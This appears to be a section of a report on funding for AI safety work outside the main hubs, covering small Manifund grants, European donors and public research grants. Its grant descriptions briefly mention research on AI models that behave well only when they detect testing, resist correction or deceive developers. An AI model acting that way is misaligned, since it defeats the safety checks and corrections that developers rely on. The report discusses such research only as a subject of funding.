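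According to Belgrade AI Safety's *AI Safety Serbia Hub Office Space for Frugal AI Safety Researchers*, Austin Chen funded the minimum request, partly because two people he respected had benefited from the project. A handful of researchers came, and one later joined a research fellowship. Nešić also found that academics and politicians took him more seriously once he had an office. But he had hoped for about five people at a time and got far fewer. By mid-2024 the rent money had run out, and he was covering the gap himself. Chen then gave another $1,100.

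Nešić believed the office needed a paid manager to fill it. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of LTFF, supported the Serbian group's other work but not the office. His revised proposal asked for money for a half-time manager and listed no confirmed larger funder. The project raised about $10,500 in total on Manifund, according to the platform's list of proposals, *Long-Term Future Fund*. That would cover roughly a year and a half of rent, with nothing left for staff.

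WhiteBox Research in Manila wanted to train Filipinos in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In 2023 it received $12,420 through Manifund, including $12,000 from the regrantor Renan Araujo. According to co-founder Brian Tan, WhiteBox spent about $8,800 of this on salaries and the rest on running costs such as a retreat, room rental and food. LTFF approved a grant of $61,460 that November. WhiteBox chose 13 of 53 applicants for a five-month part-time fellowship, and 10 of the 13 continued into the research phase.

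WhiteBox Research asked for $136,240, or at least $86,400, to fund a second group of fellows. The donor group Meta Charity Funders turned it down. WhiteBox's public appeal on Manifund raised $2,005 from 14 donations, which Tan used for salaries in September 2024. LTFF approved another $93,200 that month, enough for the cheaper version of the plan.

LTFF, a larger funder, made its first grant to WhiteBox three months before the fellowship began, so its managers were backing a plan and a team rather than results. Araujo's grant may have reassured them, or they may have made the same judgment on their own. LTFF supplied over 90% of the money in these four awards, but it was not a lasting source because it almost stopped making grants in 2025.

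### What comes after a small grant

WhiteBox's budget for nine months, with fewer than four full-time staff, was $136,240, nearly seven times the $20,000 maximum for a Rapid Grant. The twelve foreign groups in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round received an average of about $242,000, twelve times that maximum. Spending $20,000 well shows that a group can run one event or one pilot, but a core funder wants to know whether it can manage employees for two years.

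Since 2026, groups have been able to move from smaller to larger grants in stages. A group can try an idea with a Rapid Grant, then apply for a BlueDot Seed Grant covering 6 to 12 months, then approach Project Tailwind. BlueDot offers to introduce its seed grantees to Coefficient Giving and Longview. Coefficient also funds BlueDot, so a group may depend on the same donor at every stage.

Few grants are made at the middle stage of this route. BlueDot has made about 70 Rapid Grants for every Seed Grant. That ratio overstates the problem, because most people who receive $3,000 for computing or a conference never meant to start an organization. Still, BlueDot has made only 19 Seed Grants worldwide, and all ten projects it was publicly asking people to start in November were in biosecurity.

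Critics can argue that small grants create projects nobody will sustain. When Chen gave the Belgrade office more money, he worried that funding at this level might keep it open without letting it grow enough to be useful. A co-working space with two people in it offers little community, and a large funder who visits will see an underused room. The founder works unpaid and spends evenings on the next application. On this view, a funder should either pay for a manager or let the project close.

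Manifund replies that a few large successes make up for many disappointments. Its regrantors gave $143,000 in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million grant. A $7,200 grant funded five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Neuronpedia's first funding was $2,500, and DeepMind and Anthropic now use its interpretability tools.

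These cases show that tiny grants can matter, but Manifund chose them for a fundraising appeal. Manifund values its Timaeus stake at 53 times the original grants, based on money raised later. A commenter on Austin Chen's essay objected that such figures measure how well a funder predicted what other funders would support, not what the project achieved. The successes are also weak evidence about isolated founders, because Long already had strong professional links to leading AI companies, which most applicants in Belgrade or Manila lack.

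A better defense of small grants is that a pilot can be worth its cost even if it ends. Ten people in Manila reached the research phase of a course that did not exist a year earlier, and five were later invited to join a research program run by Apart Research, another training group. For about $10,000, funders also learned that a cheap office with no manager attracts few visitors. This defense works only if someone decides in advance when the pilot will end, and small top-up grants make that decision easy to postpone.

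Repayment might help small funders take more of these risks. In a discussion of *When you donate can matter more than where*, one participant imagined a small funder giving a project $50,000 and Coefficient later giving it $500,000, of which $50,000 would go back to the small funder. Small funders would then have a reason to support the projects most likely to grow, instead of leaving them to Coefficient. But they would be repaid only for projects that a large funder later funded, and the Belgrade office would still have needed someone to pay for a manager.

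## European donors and foundations

AI safety groups that outgrow small grants usually approach Coefficient Giving, but some now have another option in three European funders: Macroscopic in Switzerland, the Astralis Foundation in Britain and Sweden, and the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin. All three fund work on catastrophic AI risk. Their plans for 2026 total up to $210 million, though some of that is for other causes. Europe's established foundations also fund AI work, but mostly on other problems, such as discrimination and the power of technology companies.

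### Three funders of work on catastrophic risk

Most of the figures in this table come from the November digest by Manifund.

| | Macroscopic | Astralis | GTR AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for 2026 | Up to $100 million, all causes | About $100 million | About $10 million |
| Source of money | Own assets, probably including early Anthropic shares | More than a dozen donors | Jan Beckers, a German investor |
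| Grant size | $100,000 to $15 million | Roughly $2 million on average so far | Not published |
| Way in | Email, with little chance of a reply | Occasional open calls | Rolling applications |
| Staff | 17 | 12 | 4 |

Ruairí Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded Macroscopic, previously called the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Polaris Ventures, in 2019. It does not seek donations, and Manifund's profile lists no outside donor. At least part of its wealth probably comes from investing in start-ups. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists past investments in Anthropic's Series A and Series B, two of the company's earliest funding rounds. Anthropic is now worth far more, so even a small stake could pay for years of grants if Macroscopic kept it.

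AI safety groups can expect less than the $100 million ceiling. According to Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, that figure covers investments as well as grants, and the causes include animal welfare and work against fanatical ideologies. Macroscopic describes the whole $100 million as giving on its own grants page, so investments may be additional. Some of the AI money goes to AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that people should protect. Macroscopic made about $30 million in grants in 2025.

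Within AI safety, Macroscopic focuses mainly on misuse by malevolent people and conflict between advanced AI systems. Its staff list includes only one AI program, AI governance, which has a single grants director, so very few people probably decide which policy groups get money. Past grantees include the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Institute for Law & AI, a program at New York University and the Cooperative AI Foundation. None of these is a continental European group. The Cooperative AI Foundation pays for the research fellowship in Cape Town, so some Swiss money may have reached South Africa through it.

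Astralis is much more interested in work outside the United States. It funds AI safety groups and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and safety and governance work in Europe. Its named grantees are the Simon Institute, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the European Union team of the Institute for Law & AI. The first two also have grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Having Astralis as a second large donor may help them more than a bigger grant from that fund would.

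Astralis's funding has become less concentrated. An early recruitment profile, Escape the City's *Astralis Foundation*, describes a new initiative led by one "major European philanthropist", with $15 million to $45 million expected in its first year. Astralis now works mainly through a pooled fund called Shared Horizons and says that no single donor dominates. It raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, an average of more than $20 million a year, toward the lower end of the range expected for the first year.

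In an August 2026 job posting, Astralis said it had "mobilized" more than $60 million that year and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of it. The same posting gives $100 million in grants as the goal for 2027, so "mobilized" probably includes money that Astralis has raised but not yet granted. Groups may not receive all of it until 2027.

The GTR AI Safety Fund is newer and smaller than the other two, but the easiest of the three to approach. Jan Beckers and his sister Lisa set up its parent, the Global Technology Risk Foundation, in 2023. In September 2026, Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year (*German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million*, 2026). He started six companies before he was 29, invested early in Delivery Hero, and bought shares in Facebook and LinkedIn before they went public, according to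 Founders Pledge's *Jan Beckers*. He is now chief investment officer of the fund manager BIT Capital.

Applicants to GTR send a one-to-three-page proposal and a CV, and the staff aim to reply within 21 days with a decision or an invitation to talk. GTR funds people at any career stage and doesn't require a fixed project. Their work can cover subjects ranging from loss of control and biological weapons to international agreements and the concentration of power. Although applicants can live anywhere, three of the four grantees that Manifund names are German: the KIRA Center, Safe AI Germany and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, formerly called OAISIS. The fourth is Apollo Research, which started in London. GTR's four staff members can't easily check applicants in distant countries, so its future grants may also go mostly to people they or their contacts know.

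### Whose money they accept

Astralis has the strictest donor rule that Manifund describes for the three. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. Astralis explains part of the appeal to people working on policy in a job advertisement, *AI Governance Fund Lead*, which says that in some jurisdictions "European capital commands a premium". An official in Brussels or Beijing may be more willing to listen to a policy group if its budget doesn't come from an American technology fortune. This is plausible, but the advertisement was meant to attract applicants and offers no evidence that officials behave this way.

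The rule excludes staff at AI companies, who may become some of the field's largest donors if their employers go public. It doesn't cover people or funds that only own shares in an AI company, so Astralis can work with Macroscopic despite Macroscopic's investments in Anthropic. A critic could reasonably ask why an engineer with Anthropic shares is a greater threat to independence than an investor with more of them. One answer is that an employee also depends on the company for a salary and may have duties to it as an insider, whereas an early investor has only a financial interest. That interest could still affect decisions about which regulations to support.

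Coefficient Giving has a different safeguard. In October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so Coefficient doesn't gain when a policy it funds raises a company's value. Manifund describes no similar arrangement at Macroscopic, which funds AI governance and also invests in its areas of interest. A policy group that takes Macroscopic's money has reason to ask what shares Macroscopic still owns.

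### The call for work on middle powers

In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic opened a joint call for proposals, worth about $10 million, on middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China that can still influence how AI develops. They invited researchers, writers, builders and people who convene meetings to apply, and planned to make most grants between $100,000 and $2 million.

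Julian Hazell and Oscar Delaney, who drafted the call, expect AI systems that can automate AI research to arrive within a decade and perhaps much sooner. Each generation of AI could then design the next one faster, which would leave governments little time to respond to new weapons, dangerous concentrations of power or a loss of human control. The first such systems will almost certainly be American or Chinese, but other countries make essential parts of the chip supply chain, control large markets, and have diplomats and technical experts whom both sides might trust. Hazell and Delaney conclude that these countries could use those advantages to make AI safer.

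They divide the work they want into five areas:

- recognizing the stakes
- building leverage
- using that leverage to make AI safer
- helping the great powers coordinate
- growing the field

In their examples, a middle power could host independent evaluators of AI models or act as a neutral party that checks whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement. The European Union has already passed binding rules for frontier AI companies, Britain created the first AI safety institute, and Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on research priorities. A group in Geneva that already teaches diplomats about AI could fit under several of these headings without changing its plans much.

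The objection to this theory is that leverage may not produce safety. A government that controls a vital chip component could demand access to the best models for its own companies instead of better safety tests, and would probably find that easier to explain to voters. It could also subsidize a national AI developer, adding another competitor to the race. Leverage and safety are listed separately, evidently because they are understood to be separate problems. Whether the grants help will depend heavily on the balance between the two, and it would be a poor result if nearly all the reports covered how to gain influence and very few covered how to use it.

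The sums are large for groups outside the hubs. Foreign groups in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round received an average of $242,000 each. At that size, $10 million would pay for about 41 grants, but at the upper limit of $2 million each, it would pay for only five.

Groups outside the hubs also won't receive all of this funding. The ten countries given as examples are the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, so London policy groups can compete on subjects they already know well. The list does not include India or any African or Latin American country. Good proposals from other plausible middle powers are also welcome, but an applicant in Nairobi would first have to persuade the reviewers that Kenya has enough influence to matter. For ILINA, a general training grant would probably be easier to win.

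The application form was meant to take less than an hour for someone with an existing idea, and the organizers assessed proposals as they arrived. They listed six advisors, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Applications closed on October 23. The organizers promised first replies within four weeks and final decisions within eight, so the last applicants should have an answer by December 18, 2026. If Astralis meets this timetable, it will be much faster than Schmidt Sciences or the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round.

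### What established foundations pay for

Many of Europe's older foundations fund AI work through the European AI & Society Fund, a pool that makes grants to public interest groups. Since 2020, the fund and 20 funding partners have awarded €13.6 million to organizations in 27 countries, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Beckers alone has promised nearly four times as much. Even if he takes the full seven years to give the money, GTR will spend about €7 million a year, while the pooled fund has so far averaged less than €3 million.

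Each foundation in the pool contributes fairly little. The 18 partners pledged €10 million, an average of about €560,000 each. One of the larger recent contributions is €1 million from the Postcode Loterij, a Dutch lottery foundation. The European AI & Society Fund plans to use it to support and expand a community of more than 60 organizations. Some of the fund's money comes from an American technology fortune. Luminate, a foundation that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife created, has given $1 million.

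Luminate's grant is for work on human rights and social justice. The European AI & Society Fund's *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work* names two harms, algorithmic discrimination and economic exclusion. A typical problem would be a welfare office whose software wrongly singles out immigrants for fraud investigations. A grantee might collect cases, help the people affected to complain, and press the regulator to act. This work can make governments and companies more accountable, but it doesn't require any view about whether a future AI system could escape human control.

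The European AI & Society Fund's *Four programmes to shape AI* describes grants for challenging harmful uses of AI under European law, for global governance based on human rights, for a new political agenda, and for public narratives that put people ahead of the technology industry. In its strategy for 2026 to 2030, *Reclaiming AI for people, society and planet*, the fund aims to strengthen the public interest community, bring that community more money, and improve coordination among funders and civil society against powerful interests.

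None of these programs or objectives is specifically about catastrophic risk. The share of the fund's money that goes to it is probably close to zero, though the exact figure depends on what counts as work on catastrophic risk. A group that helps enforce the EU's AI Act might work on discrimination one month and on the safety duties of frontier developers the next. Global governance grants could also help negotiators who are worried about loss of control. But an organization devoted entirely to preventing an AI catastrophe would struggle to fit any of the four programs.

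Individual foundations sometimes make an exception. Luminate committed $110,000 over 12 months to the DotAsia Foundation for the group AI Safety Asia and filed the grant under "Information Ecosystems", according to Luminate's *DotAsia Foundation*. The grant is about a ninth of what Luminate gave the European fund. The category suggests that Luminate saw the project as part of its existing work on information and the media. The grant is therefore weak evidence of interest in catastrophic risk, though it does show that a group with "AI safety" in its name can get funding.

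Other European funding for AI is much larger but supports different kinds of work. In 2025 the Norrsken Foundation, founded in Sweden by Klarna founder Niklas Adalberth, committed €300 million to European start-ups that use AI in fields such as climate, health and education, according to Reuters' *Swedish investor Norrsken earmarks $348 million for 'AI for good'* (2025). That is six times Beckers's commitment. Norrsken is investing in companies and hopes to get its money back, so a nonprofit that teaches students about AI risk could not use this funding.

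Current AI, a foundation launched in Paris in February 2025, was set up to fund "public goods" in AI. These could include tools for testing AI models, but the term is much broader. Fortune (2025) reported initial funding of $400 million from the French government, other countries, technology companies including Google and Salesforce, and philanthropic groups, one of which is part of Omidyar's philanthropy.

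### Why they fund so little work on catastrophic risk

The best-supported explanation is the foundations' mandates. Their trustees have usually committed them to human rights, democracy or social justice, and their staff and grantees are experts in those subjects. A program officer who has spent ten years supporting digital rights groups will naturally see AI as a new source of familiar problems. The European AI & Society Fund's program announcements all fit this account.

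Mandates can't be the whole explanation, however, because trustees interpret them. An AI system that killed or disempowered most people would violate human rights, so a human rights foundation could fund work to prevent it without changing its charter, but most apparently choose not to. Some may doubt that such a system is possible, and others may think that warnings about it distract governments from harm that is already happening or flatter the companies that build AI. The fund's documents don't show which of these views is common. They describe concentrated corporate power as the central danger, and GTR lists concentration of power among its subjects, so a project on that problem might appeal to both kinds of funder.

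A shortage of expert staff makes it hard to start a new program, since a foundation with one technology officer can't easily judge research on whether AI models deceive their developers. But Astralis accepts outside donors and GTR invites other funders to join it, so the foundation could contribute €500,000 to either and leave the choice of grantees to specialists, as it already does when it gives to the European AI & Society Fund. Lack of staff is therefore a better explanation of why foundations pool their money than of which pool they choose.

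Invitation-only giving explains even less, because Macroscopic and Astralis also find most of their grantees without open applications and still fund catastrophic-risk work. Closed selection affects which groups get the money once a funder has chosen a subject. It makes a foundation hard for a new group to reach, and a safety researcher in Prague may not know anyone who can arrange a meeting.

If mandates are the main barrier, a group seeking funds can look for projects that serve both AI safety and the foundation's existing goals, such as protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. If trustees' doubt about the risk is more important, a new project description won't help much, and someone would have to persuade them that the danger is real. A group that changes its plans to fit a rights program may also end up doing work that its founders consider secondary.

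### Donations from individuals

AI safety groups can raise money from individual donors through national effective-giving organizations. Effektiv Spenden in Germany, for example, recommends charities to donors and passes on their gifts, usually with local tax relief. A recommendation can bring a group many donors it would otherwise have to find one by one.

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, serves much richer donors. It operates in Britain, the United States and Germany, and Beckers is a member. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports that its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund directed just over $1 million to frontier AI projects in that period, including $301,600 to Future Matters in Berlin.

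This grant was larger than the average that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to groups abroad in 2025, so a modest fund can matter a great deal to one recipient. Raising the same amount from ordinary donors would be harder, because it would take about 440 people giving the Emerging Challenges Fund's average of about $690 each. Smaller donations are more useful as an addition to a core grant, because the group can spend them freely and no single donor can withdraw them all.

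### Is European engagement still limited?

Jaan Tallinn is providing $34.1 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round. If he counts as a European donor, his contribution and the $210 million that Macroscopic, Astralis and GTR plan to give for the year total about $244 million, nearly a quarter of what Coefficient expects to give.

The comparable total for 2025 was roughly $84 million: $30 million from Macroscopic, perhaps $20 million from Astralis, and $34 million from Tallinn. That was about a fifth of the $409 million from Coefficient, the largest American funder. European giving may almost triple in a year, but Coefficient's is growing nearly as fast, so the ratio would rise only slightly.

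The 2026 total is also an upper bound, since it includes Macroscopic's funding for other causes and money Astralis may not grant until 2027. Some money may be counted twice. Astralis's homepage quotes Beckers, which suggests he may be one of its donors, and Macroscopic is helping to pay for the middle-powers call that Astralis runs.

"Limited engagement" still describes Europe's established foundations well, but it no longer describes the new technology donors, a few of whom now give amounts that only Coefficient and a handful of other American funders exceed. A second or third large funder may now consider the work of a group in Prague or Singapore, but about 30 people at Macroscopic, Astralis and GTR make the decisions, and only GTR accepts applications all year.

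## Public research grants

Public research agencies award money in open competitions with published rules, so applicants don't need to know a grantmaker. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's agency for basic research, offers early-career scientists Starting Grants of up to €1.5 million over five years, several times the average foreign grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. But agencies usually want an established employer and a research record, and the ERC takes most of a year to decide.

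### How a university group wins a grant

A European Research Council (ERC) grant goes to a host institution, which employs the researcher and manages the money. The researcher can have any nationality, but the host must be in the European Union or in a country associated with the EU's research program, such as Switzerland, Israel or the United Kingdom. Most hosts are universities and research institutes. The council's *ERC Starting Grants 2026 List of Principal Investigators* (2026) also includes Andremacon, an Italian limited company, so an independent AI safety nonprofit might also be eligible. It would have a harder time convincing reviewers that it can support a scientific team for five years.

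Applicants submit proposals to a panel of scientists from one broad discipline. The panel reads a short version first, then sends the best proposals to outside specialists and interviews the applicants. A proposal to study whether AI models deceive their users would probably go to the computer science panel, where it would compete with proposals on cryptography and the theory of algorithms.

The European Research Council (ERC) funded 421 of 4,807 proposals, or 8.8%, in its 2026 Starting Grant competition, according to its *ERC Starting Grants* (2026). EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026* gives the previous year's rate as 12.2%. National agencies can offer smaller grants with better odds. The Austrian Science Fund approved 108 of 407 applications, or 27%, at one of its 2026 meetings, so a national grant may be a more realistic first step.

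Applicants for the European Research Council's (ERC) 2026 Starting Grants waited nearly 11 months for a decision. The ERC stopped taking applications on October 14, 2025, according to its *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025), and announced the winners on September 3, 2026. The host institution then had to sign a grant agreement before any money arrived. A proposal about weaknesses in the newest AI models could easily be out of date by then.

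ERC grants include a flat 25% for overhead on top of most direct costs. A host that receives the full €1.5 million can keep about €300,000, which leaves €240,000 a year for the research. The ERC estimates that its 421 grants will create more than 2,700 jobs, or about six per grant, so many of the people hired are probably doctoral students or on short contracts.

Other agencies pay hosts less than the ERC does for indirect costs. For a project with £200,000 in salaries and £100,000 in other direct costs, the ERC's formula would add £75,000. The standard rate in *Eligible expenditure*, the rules of the British government research agency ARIA, would add £55,000. A Canadian call for proposals, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), covers only direct costs, so the university has to pay the indirect costs itself.

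Universities often have fixed salary scales too. In Germany, most university researchers are paid on a public-sector scale set by duties and experience, so a professor with a large grant still can't match what an AI company pays. The top salary in the ACS hiring notice, $300,000, is far above any such scale. This may be one reason ACS, although part of Charles University, receives philanthropic money through a separate charity.

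### One researcher or a consortium

The ERC is part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research program for 2021 to 2027. Horizon Europe also funds consortia, which normally need at least three independent organizations from different countries. The members share one grant and one work plan, and they respond to a call in which the European Commission has already described the results it wants. ERC applicants choose their own research questions, so a researcher with an unusual idea about AI alignment can propose it without waiting for a suitable call.

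A consortium can be easier for a small nonprofit, because a university can coordinate the project while the nonprofit takes a modest share of the work. It can also include organizations that can't host an ERC grant. An organization in Kenya, for example, can be a paid partner in many Horizon Europe consortia. The Commission aims to tell consortia the result within five months and sign the grant within eight. It usually pays part of the money in advance, which matters to groups with small reserves.

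The drawback is that someone has to invite the nonprofit. Universities tend to choose partners they have worked with before, so connections matter again, even though the call is open to organizations without them.

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, is a Horizon Europe network of universities, institutes and companies. CISPA, a German center for information security, coordinates it. Members study how to certify that AI systems are robust, how to train models without exposing private data, and how to keep people in control of important decisions. The last subject overlaps with work on catastrophic risk, but much of the rest would be useful even if AI never became much more capable.

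ERC money is spread across Europe very differently from AI safety philanthropy. German hosts won 89 Starting Grants in 2026, nearly twice as many as British hosts. Czech hosts won only six, two of them at Charles University, for projects on computer memory and on writers who use minority languages. People outside Europe can win a grant if they are willing to move there, and can request up to €2 million extra to set up a laboratory. All 21 who did so this year were based in the United States or Canada.

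### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project funds research on making AI systems follow human intentions and keeping them under control. Researchers in any country could apply for £50,000 to £1 million.

The UK's AI alignment project began with £15 million. Open Philanthropy had funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In February 2026, new partners raised the project's total to £27 million, and the AI Security Institute named the first 60 funded projects in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

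Much of the coalition consists of public bodies. AISI's British partners are ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder. Canada takes part through its AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organization that receives both public and private money. Australia takes part through the AI Safety Institute in its industry department.

The companies backing the grants are OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The other backers are Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy and Sympatico Ventures. OpenAI is providing £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. A researcher seeking a government grant to avoid money from AI companies would therefore need to ask which partner is paying.

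The launch offer included £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). AISI has described the £27 million both as the money available and as the money awarded. If all of it went to the 60 projects, the average would be £450,000.

Applicants to the Alignment Project first sent a short proposal, including up to 500 words on the problem and their solution. The AI Security Institute (AISI) judged whether it was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce usable results, and whether the team could do the work. Each shortlisted team then spent about three weeks improving its plan with an AISI researcher, who had no vote in the final decision. An independent panel assessed the full application. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder could also apply its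 own criteria.

AISI received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101, so it rejected at least 87% at the first stage. Of those shortlisted, 59% won grants. Shortlisting first saves applicants a lot of work, because most of those who fail never have to write a full budget and research plan.

The planned timetable was much faster than the ERC's. Applications closed on September 10, 2025, and AISI planned to decide by November 19. The government announced the winners on February 20, 2026, still only a little over five months after the deadline, though some winners probably knew earlier.

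AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on agreed milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. An average project lasting one year would cost £37,500 a month, so a nonprofit might have to spend £75,000, or two months' costs, before its first payment arrived. A university can usually cover that from its own accounts, but a group like the one in Belgrade, which ran out of money for its €550 monthly rent, could not.

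*The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), lets grantees claim 20% of salary costs as overhead without further paperwork, or calculate and justify a different figure. Grantees can't use the grant for lobbying, staff training or registering a new organization. Foreign applicants convert their budgets into pounds on the day they apply, and AISI pays them in pounds. If the pound then falls, the grantee loses money. The budget can't include a reserve for this because AISI doesn't fund contingency costs.

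Another round of grants is also uncertain. In February, the AI Security Institute (AISI) promised to open one in the summer. *The Alignment Project* now lists applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and nonprofits worldwide, according to its grants page.

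### How open was it to outsiders?

The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, but the winners came from only eight, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A country that sends one application will probably win nothing even in a fair contest, so these figures don't show that AISI mostly ignored applicants from the other 34 countries.

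Applicants from eight of the 42 countries won grants. Either applications were extremely concentrated in a few countries, or applicants from elsewhere did worse than average. AISI's totals don't show which, because they don't divide the applications by country. If five countries sent most of the applications, the other 37 sent one each, and every application had the same 7.5% chance, about three of the 37 would win a grant, making eight countries with the top five. If each of the 37 had sent five applications, about twelve of them would have won, for a total of 17 countries.

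The fairest test for bias would compare the success rates of applicants with similar records in different countries. A lower success rate alone wouldn't prove bias, since some countries have very few researchers with relevant experience. The count of eight may leave out foreign collaborators, because AISI signs the grant agreement only with the lead applicant's host organization.

The three projects AISI highlighted in its announcement are all in North America. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system with little capacity to act on its own. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying what rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make AI training more predictable. LawZero shows that an independent nonprofit can win a grant, but Bengio is one of the world's best-known computer scientists, so its success is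 a poor guide to what a new group in Manila could expect.

AISI welcomed applicants who were new to alignment research and offered to pair independent applicants with an organization that could receive the grant. However, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) required lead applicants to have an employment contract with their host for the whole grant, which excluded most doctoral students from leading a project. Applicants who couldn't show relevant past work were also less likely to succeed.

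The Alignment Project was therefore more open to an economist who had never studied AI than to a career changer who had read about alignment for years but published nothing. Recruiting professors at strong universities makes sense if alignment research lacks ideas from other sciences, but the project has probably done less to help if the field needs people in more countries.

### Programs in Canada and Singapore

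Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project funds four Canadian projects. Each gets C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Their subjects are similar to those that philanthropic funders support. One team is looking for mathematical guarantees against misbehavior when several AI agents work together, and another is testing whether further training can correct a model that resists correction.

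These grants are part of a larger program that CIFAR runs for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the program has C$27 million and planned to focus first on current and emerging risks rather than possible threats to humanity's survival. CIFAR gave C$700,000 to each of two research networks, one on AI systems' bias against dialects and the other on fake evidence in court, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. Together, the two networks received more than twice as much as the four alignment projects will get in their first year.

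CIFAR's catalyst projects are smaller, at up to C$70,000 a year for two years. The lead researcher must have a faculty post at a Canadian university, so an independent nonprofit can't apply alone. Its researchers can join a team, though, as one from FAR.AI has done on a project about misinformation. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists eight winning projects, most of which study social and political problems, such as Indigenous control of data and the effect of chatbots on voters. One that is closer to alignment examines whether an AI system's apparent empathy can mislead patients and doctors.

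Singapore funded one institution, the Digital Trust Centre, which the government founded in 2022 and which became the country's AI safety institute in 2024. Only part of the center's national grant of 50 million Singapore dollars can reasonably count as funding for AI safety, since the center predates its safety role and also works on privacy technology. Independent groups such as the Singapore AI Safety Hub do not automatically receive any of the grant.

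### Trustworthy AI and catastrophic risk

European officials often use the term "trustworthy AI", which covers fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability and human oversight. This includes problems that wouldn't cause a very large-scale disaster, such as a hiring tool that rejects women. A public grant for "safe" or "trustworthy" AI may therefore have little to do with the work of most groups in this report.

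Four public grants outside the UK come closer. One is in Tübingen (ELLIS Institute, 2026), two are in Canada (Brooks), and one is from the ERC. The amount given for the ERC grant is the normal maximum, and the amount given for the Tübingen grant is the Alignment Project's usual range.

| Lead researchers | Funder | Money and duration | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, Tübingen | Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million; two years | Whether AI models can tell that someone is testing them |
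| Zhijing Jin, Toronto | Canada, through the Alignment Project | C$165,000; one year | Guarantees against misbehavior by groups of AI agents |
| Bei Jiang, Alberta | Canada, through the Alignment Project | C$165,000; one year | Estimating the chance of very rare failures |
| Robert Gorwa, Berlin | ERC | Up to €1.5 million; up to five years | The politics and practice of AI alignment |

The Tübingen project has the clearest connection to catastrophic risk. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, developers could release a dangerous system after it passes every safety check. The grant supports five full-time researchers, who plan to develop ways to measure models' ability to detect tests and reduce its effects. Jiang's work is also relevant because ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a billion uses. The same statistical methods would help with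 routine problems such as users getting around a chatbot's safeguards.

The full title of Gorwa's ERC project puts "alignment" in quotation marks and refers to "politics and practices", so he is probably studying how companies and governments define and use the idea, not trying to align a model. His work could still be valuable to people who write AI law. Counting grants with "alignment" in the title would therefore give a misleading total.

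Such a count would also miss useful research. Other ERC winners this year will study how language models generalize beyond their training and how to make their reasoning more reliable. Neither project's title mentions safety, but both could help people predict a model's behavior. Reasonable estimates of public spending on catastrophic risk could easily differ by a factor of several, depending on whether they include such work.

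### What public money can replace

Public grants suit university researchers much better than training programs or policy groups. An agency can pay for a study of how AI models behave under testing, but it has less reason to fund a seminar for undergraduates in Nairobi, which produces few research papers. A policy group such as the Simon Institute could propose research on international agreements, but it would need to check whether its recommendations to officials count as lobbying under the grant's rules. Even with a grant, training programs and policy groups would still need core funding.

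Critics often say that peer reviewers favor established fields, because those fields supply most of the reviewers. The European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants 2026 Statistics* (2026) reports almost identical success rates across the council's three broad domains, at 8.6% for physical sciences and engineering, 8.8% for social sciences and humanities and 9.0% for life sciences. These figures provide little evidence for or against the criticism, because they are too broad to show any bias against a young subject such as alignment.

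Agencies can help researchers with few publications by changing what reviewers look for. In its catalyst call, CIFAR gave 35% of the marks to potential social impact, 25% to originality and significance, and only 15% to the applicants' research excellence. It also set the subject in advance, so applicants didn't have to persuade reviewers from other fields that AI safety deserved money. This probably makes a dedicated call the best public option for a researcher with a good idea and a short publication list.

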